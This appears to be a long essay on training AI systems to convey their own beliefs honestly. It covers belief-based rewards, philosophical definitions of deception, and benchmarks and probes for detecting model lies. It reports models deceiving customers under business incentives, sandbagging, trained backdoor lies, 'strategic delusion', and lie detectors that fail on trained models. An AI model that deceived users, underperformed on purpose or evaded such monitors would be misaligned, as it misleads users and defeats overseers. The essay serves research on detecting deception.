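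The remaining candidates don't require anyone to know whether the user should take the job. Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict what other respondents say. Other methods look for the model's own view in its answers to other questions or in its internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests whether reading a model's activations can recover information about its answers' correctness that its stated confidence misses. If a model gives the start-up a 0.2 chance of surviving but tells the user that it will probably survive, a reliable reading of that estimate would reveal the mismatch without anyone having to wait two years to see what happens to the company.

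## Replacing the truth with the model's own beliefs

A grader can turn that mismatch into a reward by taking a score designed for questions with known answers and replacing the ground truth with the model's own belief. The model then loses reward for leading the user to believe something the model doesn't, and the grader no longer needs to know whether the start-up will survive. But the new reward doesn't penalize the model for leading the user to a false belief that the model shares. It trains the model to be honest, which makes the model truthful only to the extent that its beliefs are correct.

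### The logarithmic reward

The reward that Band and colleagues used for trivia is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives the right answer. If $s$ is the true state and $b_L$ the listener's belief after reading, the reward is $\log b_L(s)$. For advice, nobody can fill in $s$. But the speaker has a belief $b_M$ of its own, with a probability for each possible state, so the grader can compute the reward that the speaker would expect:

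$$R_{\text{own}}=\sum_s b_M(s)\,\log b_L(s)$$

Suppose the model gives the start-up a 0.7 chance of surviving. A reply that leaves the user at 0.9 earns 0.7 log 0.9 + 0.3 log 0.1 = −0.76, and a reply that leaves the user at 0.7 earns −0.61, the most that any final belief can earn.

Adding and subtracting $\log b_M(s)$ inside the sum splits it into two parts:

$$\sum_s b_M(s)\log b_L(s)=-H(b_M)-\mathrm{KL}(b_M,b_L)$$

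Here $H(b_M)=-\sum_s b_M(s)\log b_M(s)$ is the entropy of the speaker's belief, a measure of how unsure the speaker is. The other part, $\mathrm{KL}(b_M,b_L)=\sum_s b_M(s)\log\frac{b_M(s)}{b_L(s)}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs match and positive otherwise. (The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the same quantity to compare the output probabilities of two models.)

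Only the divergence depends on what the speaker says. The entropy depends on the speaker's belief alone, and including it pays the model for being certain:

| Speaker's belief | Listener's final belief | Entropy part | Divergence part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

The speaker in the second row is almost sure that the start-up will survive but leaves the user in considerable doubt. It still gets more reward than the speaker in the first row, which conveys its belief exactly. When the answer is known, a speaker risks losing a lot of reward by making the listener sure of the wrong thing. That risk disappears when the speaker's own belief replaces the known answer, and training could then make the model surer of everything, including its mistakes.

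The remedy is to drop the entropy and use $-\mathrm{KL}(b_M,b_L)$ as the reward. This makes no difference if the grader reads the model's belief once per question, before any reply, because the entropy is then the same for every reply and GRPO subtracts it out when it compares replies within a group. But if the model reasons before it answers and the grader reads the belief after the reasoning, the entropy varies between attempts. If it were kept in the reward, attempts in which the model's reasoning made it more certain would get a higher reward.

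Scoring the change in the listener's belief, as belief misalignment does, doesn't solve this either. The entropy cancels, but the reward now includes the initial distance between the speaker's and listener's beliefs, $\mathrm{KL}(b_M,b_L^0)$. If the listener starts at 0.5, that distance equals log 2 minus the entropy, so being certain raises the speaker's reward exactly as much as before.

### The absolute-distance version

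Belief misalignment needs only one substitution. The list of true features $\phi$ gives way to $b_M$, now a list of the speaker's probabilities for those features:

$$\frac{1}{n_D}\left(\lVert b_M-b_L^{n_D}\rVert_1-\lVert b_M-b_L^{0}\rVert_1\right)$$

The listener's part of Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model stays the same, because the listener has no access to the truth and updates on what the speaker says.

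Replacing the truth with the speaker's own belief also fixes a problem with absolute distance. When the distance is measured from the true answer, an unsure speaker has a reason to make the listener certain. When it is measured from a belief of 0.7, the distance is $|0.7-q|$, which is smallest when the listener's final probability $q$ is also 0.7. This works only if the 0.7 goes inside the distance. Averaging the truth-based distance over the speaker's beliefs, as the logarithmic version does, gives $0.7-0.4q$ again, which is smallest at $q=1$ and so rewards overconfidence. The grader also has to record intermediate values of the listener's belief. If it records only 0 or 1, the speaker scores best when the listener's belief is recorded as 1, the closest available value to 0.7.

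With squared distance, both routes give $(q-0.7)^2$, apart from a constant of 0.21 that corresponds to the entropy and should be dropped for the same reason.

The economics paper *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) already uses a squared penalty of this kind. In its model, a sender sees a noisy signal of the true state, reports to a receiver, and gains when the receiver's estimate goes up. The penalty for lying grows with the squared gap between the report and what the agreed language prescribes. The penalty for deception grows with the squared gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own expectation. Suppose the average state is 0 and the signal's noise has the same variance as the state. A sender who sees 10 then expects the state to be 5, and faces no penalty for deception if the receiver also estimates 5, even if the state is really 12.

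In this model, raising the deception cost makes reports more informative but also more exaggerated, and raising the lying cost does the opposite. The exaggeration misleads nobody because the receiver knows the sender's incentives and discounts what it hears. That assumption is less safe for chatbots. If, during training, a simulated listener learned to discount a chatbot's praise, the chatbot could learn to exaggerate its praise to compensate, and would then mislead a user who took it at face value.

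### A pitch that turns out to be right

Suppose a model is selling shares that it thinks have a 0.3 chance of paying off. Its pitch raises the customer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, and the shares do pay off.

| Reference | Distance before | Distance after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Model's belief (0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

These scores are penalties, so a negative score is good. The truth-based score credits the model with informing the customer, but the own-belief score penalizes it for talking up shares it expected to fail.

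Part of this disagreement is due to chance. If the model's 0.3 is well calibrated, seven in ten such shares fail, and each failure gives the same pitch a truth-based score of +0.2. The average is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.08, so over many sales the truth-based reward also discourages the pitch. With a proper score such as squared distance, the two rewards rank replies the same way on average whenever the model's probabilities are calibrated, but the own-belief reward avoids the noise from individual outcomes. If the model is too pessimistic and six in ten such shares pay off, the average truth-based score is −0.04. Training on the truth would then reinforce a pitch that contradicts what the model believes, at least until the model corrects its belief.

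The table below shows the four possible cases, assuming that the shares pay off and that the customer initially gives them a 0.5 chance of doing so. A model with the right belief puts that chance at 0.8, and a model with the wrong belief puts it at 0.2.

| Model's belief | What the model conveys | Customer ends at | Truth-based score | Own-belief score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.8) | Its belief | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
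| Right (0.8) | The opposite | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong (0.2) | Its belief | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong (0.2) | The opposite | 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The two rewards agree when the model is right. When it is wrong, the truth-based reward penalizes an honest mistake and favors a model that tried to mislead but failed.

### Whether deception requires a false belief

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses an example of the last row from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to send his interrogators to the wrong place, so he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the most widely accepted definition of lying, Ibbieta lied, because he said something he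 believed to be false and intended it to be believed. But he didn't deceive anyone about where his comrade was, because deceiving, unlike lying, requires causing a false belief, and the guards ended up with a true one.

Most definitions of deception keep this falsity condition. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. His fuller version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the deceiver must not believe the claim is true, but needn't believe it is false. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. An own-belief score handles this case well because it penalizes Michael for the gap between his belief, which is near 0.5, and Gertrude's, which ends near 1.

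Philosophers disagree about much of the rest. Many hold that nobody can deceive by mistake, so the speaker in the third row would not count as deceiving. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception much more widely, so that it can be unintentional and includes letting someone keep a false belief. The reward $-\mathrm{KL}(b_M,b_L)$ is closer to this view than belief misalignment is, because it scores only the listener's final beliefs and so also penalizes leaving an old false belief uncorrected.

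*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adapts Carson's definition to AI agents. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if the signaller intends to cause the target's decision, the target believes the claim, the claim is false, and the signaller does not believe it. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 percent of the time and makes a wrong call in good faith has not deceived the player.

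Ward and colleagues define belief by behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. In their example, an army that may be strong or weak always defends its position, and its enemy attacks only armies that retreat. The enemy therefore acts as though every army were strong. By this definition, the weak army doesn't believe it is strong, because it would defend either way. The definition doesn't require looking inside the agent, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behavior may not always identify beliefs, and that a continuous measure could be more precise than a yes-or-no one.

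As a training penalty, their definition would apply only to the second row of the table, where the induced belief is false and the speaker doesn't share it. Applying it requires both the ground truth and a belief reading, so it can't be used for most advice. This is arguably not much of a loss if the aim is to shape behavior.

Reinforcement learning makes behaviors more or less likely, and a misleading pitch is the same behavior whether or not the shares later pay off. The falsity condition makes more sense for compensation than for training. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that US courts typically tie damages for misstatements to the losses they caused, while the securities regulator can penalize a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it.

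### When honest answers are also true

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define truthfulness and honesty for an agent that answers questions about the value of some variable $Y$, such as whether a football player is offside. The answer $y$ is truthful if $Y=y$. It is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for every }\hat y$$

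Here $\mathcal M^A$ is the agent's own model of how the world works, which may differ from the true model $\mathcal M^*$, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it answers.

This notion of honesty is narrower than the one the own-belief reward needs. It covers only the model's answers, not what listeners conclude from them, and it requires only a best guess. A model that gives the start-up a 0.51 chance of surviving can say "it will survive" and count as honest, even though a user who takes that at face value will be far more confident than the model. Friedl and colleagues point out that the question could also be a request for the agent's probability, which would require a different definition of honesty.

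A referee can be honest without being truthful. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and repeats their occasional mistakes. Another has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both are honest, but the first is wrong because he lacks information and the second because his model of the world is bad.

Their theorem removes both causes. If what the agent observes is enough to identify the true value, then above some threshold of capability its best guess is always correct, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt almost optimally to every change in its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. Since the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, a close enough approximation gives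 it more than one half. The conditions are demanding, and career advice fails some of them:

| Condition | Meaning | Advice about the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable answer | The agent's observations leave only one possible answer | Fails, since similar companies survive and fail |
| High capability | The agent does almost as well as possible under every change in the environment | Unknown |
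| Domain dependence | Some changes in the environment call for a different policy | Probably holds |
| Unmediated task | The answer affects the reward only directly, not by changing the world | Fails if the reward depends on what happens after the user acts |
| Shared variables | The agent's model contains the same variables as the true one | Doubtful for "worth more than the money" |

(The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments of this kind, but that technical exception matters less here.) So the theorem guarantees that honesty leads to truth mainly where the truth could have been found anyway. It has little bearing on forecasts, which even a perfect adviser would sometimes get wrong.

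### The dispute over which one to reward

Honesty has the advantage of always being possible. Nobody can make only true predictions about the future of a twelve-person company, but a model can report its best estimate, and an own-belief reward doesn't penalize it if that estimate turns out to be wrong.

That second point is weaker than it looks. Friedl and colleagues imagine an infallible video review that checks every call and rewards the referee for the correct ones. The referee still does best by saying what he thinks most likely, so punishing innocent errors doesn't make him dishonest. It does add noise to training, and he loses reward over things he couldn't have known. But if the reviewer is fallible and the referee can predict its mistakes, he does better by repeating them.

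*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) argues for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. Outsiders could enforce such a standard because they can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the system believes. Developers could evade an honesty standard by building systems so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what they believed. A large system made of many parts could also produce falsehoods without any part saying something it disbelieved, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the truth.

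To avoid punishing innocent errors, Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as such. This works well for matters of public record. For advice, someone still has to judge how likely a claim like "you'd learn far more at the start-up" was to be false, and a model trained on that judgment learns to satisfy the judge. Checking truth is better than checking belief only when the grader can find out the truth. A developer training its own model also has access to the model's internal activations, which an outside regulator may not have.

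The standard proposed by Evans and colleagues also deliberately ignores how listeners react, so the laptop salesman who never mentions a touchscreen would meet it. For such cases, they suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading.

A model can also do harm by stating falsehoods it sincerely believes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right. If it believes that heliocentrism is false because the Pope says so, and answers accordingly, it is honest but misinforms its user. Rewarding the model for conveying its own beliefs does not correct this. Defenders of that reward can reply that developers have other ways to improve a model's knowledge, and that a model which reports its beliefs faithfully at least passes on those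 improvements. But improving a model's beliefs involves several separate problems. The same project identified seven failings, including confirmation bias and inconsistent beliefs, and found promising measures for six of them. Training against one failing rarely helped with the others.

The most serious objection is that a model that gains by saying something false, but must also be honest, can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". Suppose the share-selling model earns a reward equal to the customer's final probability $q$, minus twice the distance between $q$ and its own belief. If it believes 0.3, it does best by leaving the customer at 0.3, which earns 0.3. If it comes to believe 0.9, it can leave the customer at 0.9 and earn 0.9. Dropping the entropy doesn't prevent this, because the model now earns more sales reward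 by changing its belief. The Old Bailey prosecutor models grew worse at recognizing their own fabrications as they learned to persuade, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

One reply is to take the reference from a copy of the model made before the sales training, so that the speaker can't change it. But the copy's beliefs go out of date, so the speaker may lose reward for sharing something it has since learned. Another reply is to train the model on checkable questions at the same time, so that false beliefs lower its reward on those questions. This helps only if the convenient belief affects the checkable answers, and a belief about one company's prospects may affect very few of them.

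### The Bullshit Index

Training can also separate what a model says from what it believes without changing the belief much. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this with an index named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. For each statement, they estimate the model's internal probability $p$ that it is true by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of the answer. They also record whether the model claims in its reply that the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). The index is

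$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\sqrt{k(1-k)}\;\frac{\bar p_1-\bar p_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims. The model's average probability is $\bar p_1$ for the statements it claims are true and $\bar p_0$ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all its probabilities is $\sigma$, and the share of statements it claims are true is $k$.

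Suppose a model gives four televisions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a certain screen. If it claims that the first two have it and the others don't, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the third has it too, the index rises to 0.35. An honest mistake leaves the index low, because the claim still follows the belief. Systematic lying also leaves it low, because a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes has a correlation of −0.99. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the correlation's sign.

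Liang and colleagues used 3,600 shopping scenarios to compare small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the 8-billion-parameter model claimed the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterward. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The index rose by 0.285, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. They conclude that the model had mainly stopped committing to report the truth, rather than become confused about it. This is encouraging for a reward based on the model's own beliefs, which needs those beliefs to survive the training that corrupts the model's claims.

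The index itself would make a poor reward. It is calculated over a whole set of claims, so it can't score a single reply, and a consistent liar gets a near-perfect result. It also measures only the claims, not what the listener concludes from them, so it can miss paltering, or misleading people with true statements, which a reward based on induced beliefs could detect. In the same experiment, paltering became the most harmful of the four tactics studied, and its estimated harm to customers rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the scale Liang and colleagues used for the value of a purchase.

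Some of the paper's other figures may be unreliable. An appendix lists an index of 0.952 and a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952, so one of the columns is probably off by a factor of ten.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) proposes a related measure, the belief-commitment gap. The model rates how firmly it could defend its answer if challenged and how strongly it believes the answer, and the gap is the first rating minus the second. Because both ratings come from the model, a model that misreports its beliefs can also hide the gap.

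### Beliefs about what is worth doing

Of the four tactics that Liang and colleagues looked for, vague wording was the most common in replies about political opinions. Depending on the model, 36 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of these replies contained weasel words such as "many experts say". It is unclear how an own-belief reward should score such replies, because we don't know what the model believes.

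The formula needs a set of possible states and a probability for each. The claim "the start-up will survive" has both, but "learning is worth more than the money" may not. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers to a variable that the agent and the developers share, and leave open what an honest answer would be if the variable had no counterpart in the agent's model of the world. The traditional definition of lying has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a childless beggar who says that all his children need medical attention. Under the traditional definition, he isn't lying if he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false, even if he is trying to deceive. By the same reasoning, an adviser who thinks value judgments are neither true nor false could never lie by making one.

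A grader could treat the evaluative claim as a prediction that the user, looking back, will agree that the learning was worth more. The model can assign a probability to that prediction. But this approach rewards the adviser for conveying what the user will later approve of, and people often come to approve of whatever they chose.

Scoring the user's belief about the model's view seems more promising. When a model says "I'd take the offer", the user learns that the model, having considered the facts, favors leaving the current job. That claim about the model can be true or false even if there is no fact about which job is better. The grader can compare the user's impression of the model's view with the recommendation the model gives when it has no incentive to please anyone. The model's own assessment is the ground truth for this claim, so an honest reply is also true.

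This works only if the model has an assessment. If it recommends leaving in six of ten attempts, it may be 60 percent confident that leaving is better, or it may have no view and pick at random between two acceptable answers. A grader that counted recommendations would record 0.6 in both cases, but "I lean toward leaving" would be an honest reply only in the first.

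## Ways of reading what a model believes

To tell those two models apart, a grader needs a belief reading, a procedure that estimates what a model believes. It can use the model's answers to neutral questions, its later comments on its own reply, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers developed most of these readings to catch lies, so the readings tend to give a yes or a no, while the own-belief reward needs a probability.

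### Neutral questions

The most direct way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty this way, using 1,500 examples that each concern one proposition. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). In each example, a pressure prompt, written by hand, gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition. The model then answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times, with only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no propositions, the model also answers two indirect questions about related details, as consistency checks.

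An LLM judge converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The judge records a firm claim as yes or no, and a hedge such as "some people say" as neither. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. If the neutral answers contradict one another, or the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief", and no statement made under pressure can count as a lie.

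Ren and colleagues checked this procedure by redoing the judge's work by hand on 150 examples, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. This shows that the judge transcribes answers fairly well, but the human labelers read the same answers as the judge, so it doesn't show that the neutral answers reveal what the model believes. A second check comes closer to testing this. After GPT-4o made its statements, the researchers tried to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether it had been honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases where the benchmark had found a clear lie or a clearly honest statement.

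Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27 percent, but their developers have since replaced both models. The finding people still cite is that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a Spearman rank correlation of 87.3 percent) while the honesty score fell (−59.9 percent).

That second correlation is partly due to the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so having no belief raises a model's score. The smallest Llama tested, with 1 billion parameters, lied on only 13 percent of the examples but was explicitly honest on only 14 percent. On the rest it was evasive or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they also used a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of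 ten attempts. It seems safe to say that larger models know more without lying less, but not that size makes models dishonest.

For advice, MASK's exclusions matter more than its scores. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded propositions that are subjective or widely debated, so the benchmark contains no claims like "learning is worth more than the money". They also measured only explicit falsehoods, so a model could mislead by omission and still score as honest.

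MASK can also misread forecasts. Suppose a model thinks the start-up has a 0.7 chance of surviving, and says yes in seven of ten attempts when asked whether it will survive. The chance that three answers agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so the benchmark would usually record that the model has no belief. Another model with the same estimate might say yes every time, because yes is the likelier answer, and the benchmark would record a firm belief without the model's doubt. A grader can avoid both errors by asking for a probability, but MASK's validation covers only definite answers, so it doesn't show how far to trust that probability.

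### Knowledge checks before a conversation

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that asks the neutral question first and discards any case in which the model gets it wrong. The model plays a customer service agent. In one case, it reads a shop policy and a customer record showing that the shop owes the customer a refund to their card, then answers a plain question about whether the customer is entitled to that refund. Next, it talks to the customer, played by another language model, with a private business objective that favors keeping the money. Some models invent a policy about opened packages, although nobody told them to lie.

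The benchmark has 112 cases from eight kinds of customer service. In 48 of them the company is right to refuse, which tests whether the model and the judge can recognize a justified refusal. Of the 18 models studied, 16 have published results for the knowledge check. They passed it in 89 to 100 percent of the cases where the customer was in the right, and made false claims in at most 2.1 percent of conversations when they had no incentive to. With the business objective, all 18 models made false claims in an average of about 24 percent of conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed at or near zero, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in more than half of its conversations. With an explicit instruction to deceive, the average rose to about 69 percent.

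This design is stronger than MASK's in one respect, because the incentive operates over a whole conversation in which the customer can push back. But the check establishes only that the model believes the customer is entitled to the remedy. If the model also invents a fee or a deadline, the check can't show whether it believed the fee or deadline was real. In about a third of the conversations that counted as lies under the business objective, the model mentioned the correct remedy at some point. Counting only conversations in which it never did lowers the lying rate from 21.9 to 14.7 percent for the 15 models with saved conversations.

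The check is easy to trust because the model has just read the answer. A model that passes has shown that it can apply a returns policy to a customer's record, so there is little reason to doubt that it "knows" the result. This kind of check can't be used for questions such as whether a particular user should join a particular start-up, because no document contains the answer.

### Asking the model afterwards

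A grader can also ask a model afterward whether it believed what it said. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of AI agents that try to influence each other. One agent sought approval for a flawed proposal, such as code with a security vulnerability, and another agent reviewed it. After each run, the researchers asked the first agent whether it had made any statement it believed to be false. When the agents had been told to deceive, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged its false claims 100 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 18 percent of the time.

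The study counted a claim as false if the scenario's documents contradicted it, so Sonnet's figure could mean either that it hid its lies or that it believed much of what it said. Human annotators judged 89 percent of the findings from these self-reports to be correct, but they saw only statements that an agent had admitted were false, along with the agent's correction, and judged whether the correction was right. We therefore can't infer much from the 89 percent about lies that agents didn't admit. Smith, Guo and colleagues point out that one of the study's measures of deception includes only runs in which the agent acknowledged its false claim, so it overrepresents the more candid models.

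*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, raises a more basic objection, which he calls "deferred commitment". Suppose you tell a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". You do this many times with the randomness in its output switched off, so every run is identical up to that point. Then you switch the randomness on and ask for the number. You may get 7 in one run and 3 in another. The model can't have chosen different numbers in identical runs, so at least some of its reports describe a choice it never made.

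In the same way, a model that recommended the start-up might say afterwards that it had given the company a 0.4 chance, even though it had formed no estimate until the grader asked. The objection is weaker for facts that a model reliably recalls, such as the capital of France, than for judgments it may make up on the spot, and advice consists largely of such judgments. Shkolnikov argues only that a later report is not enough to show that a particular belief existed earlier. He does not deny that models can have something like beliefs.

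The wording of the question also matters, because the two ratings behind the belief-commitment gap in *Confidently Deceptive* can change separately. On one set of ethical scenarios, researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that sounded honest. For the answers a monitor classed as deceptive, the model rated its commitment to defending the answer at 0.44 on average and its belief that the answer was true at 0.07. Asking the model to report the highest confidence it could justify raised the commitment rating to 0.85, while the belief rating stayed low, at 0.05. A question like "How confident are you?" could elicit either rating, so a grader should ask specifically for the probability that the claim is true.

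Used that way, self-reports carry real information. Nobody had asked for false answers in a further set of tests, but some answers were deceptive anyway. Ranking answers by the model's reported belief separated the deceptive ones from the rest fairly well. For Qwen, a deceptive answer had the lower reported belief about 88 percent of the time on one benchmark and 86 percent on another, where chance would be 50. The low ratings also persisted when the researchers showed finished answers to the same model in a fresh conversation. It gave the deceptive answers average probabilities of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, and the others 0.77 to 0.81. (Because the model could read the answer it was rating, this may be a new judgment instead of a memory of an old one.)

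The method failed on models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their own false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. *Confidently Deceptive* interprets this as a sign that they behave as though they believe the false answers. Another possibility is that the training changed what the models report along with what they answer, and self-reports alone can't show which explanation is correct.

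### Classifiers on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a score, such as the probability that the model is lying. To train one, researchers record activations while the model follows instructions to be honest or to lie, then fit the classifier to tell the two cases apart. Probes are appealing because their scores can conflict with the model's statements about itself.

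Testing a probe requires examples of lying, which are harder to get than they seem. If you train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe it, or it may produce the words as a reflex without representing them as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. That makes earlier results hard to interpret, because a detector is correct not to flag a sincere model.

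Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some fabricate academic citations when they answer questions about AI safety. Others underperform on maths questions in English, or assume that every user is a woman. The models acknowledge these behaviours in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

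The models had learned from examples that included such reasoning, so the reasoning itself could have been imitation. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave some of the models tasks that depended on the belief but didn't ask about it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use *allée* instead of *allé* when it translates into French a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery. The models based on the newer Qwen acted on the gender they had learned in 78 percent of such tests, and those based on the older Qwen did so in 60 percent. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of a new set of questions, some disguised as interview puzzles for a hedge fund job. This is about the best evidence of belief in any of these studies, because the belief affects what the models do on tasks they never trained on.

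Cooney and colleagues then compared several lie detectors. The figures below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest. Guessing scores 0.5. The prompted lies are false answers to trivia questions, which the models gave because their instructions encouraged lying.

| Detector | What goes in | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
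|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All of these detectors worked reasonably well on prompted lies, and across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, they worked better on the more capable ones. On the trained models, two of the detectors did little or no better than guessing. A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 there, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Written reasoning is also a limited source, because a model does not always write down what drives its answer, and more capable models may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

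Part of the drop comes from the threshold score above which each detector labels a reply a lie. The researchers had set it so that a detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. Without a threshold, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply falls from 0.91 to 0.75 for the Apollo probe, which is still well above chance. The choice of threshold can make a large difference. The original Apollo work reported catching at least 96 percent of lies with 1 percent false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2 percent.

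The training itself seems to explain the Did-You-Lie probe's decline. The probe scored 0.85 when the researchers produced the gender assumption through instructions instead of training. The other two detectors performed poorly on this kind of lie whether it came from training or instructions. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

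Even a reliable lie detector would not provide all the information the own-belief reward requires. If a model says the start-up will survive and the detector flags a lie, we learn that the model probably expects failure, but not whether it puts the chance of survival at 0.4 or 0.05. The detector would also miss cases where the model misleads the user with only true statements.

### Activations turned into words

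Newer tools convert activations into text. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In principle, a grader could ask it what the speaker thinks of the start-up without relying on the speaker's answer. Cooney and colleagues mention oracles as a possible way to verify beliefs but say that it can be difficult to get enough reliable and general evidence from them. They cite a March 2026 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and others, "Current activation oracles are hard to use".

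The KnownLieBench paper includes a small trial of a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into scores for the words it might produce. The researchers gave two models 16 short scenarios about whether a customer was entitled to something, and measured how far the lens scored "yes" above "no" under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deny the entitlement. The readings were similar under both instructions at the customer's question, but lower under the instructions to deceive at the start of the model's answer.

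A good reading of a model's belief should stay the same when the model starts to lie. This one moved toward the coming lie, as you would expect if it partly measured what the model was about to say. The earlier reading is more promising. For Qwen3.5-27B, it distinguished entitled from unentitled customers before the model answered. The other model, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such clear pattern. The paper warns against treating any of these readings as a direct measure of belief, which seems right given that it covers two models and 16 scenarios.

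### Beliefs that change with the context

A neutral reading helps only if the model still believes the same thing when it talks to the user. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often assume this and are sometimes wrong. In one experiment, they told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and under normal circumstances it was very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and comparing it with an answer from another conversation would wrongly label it a lie.

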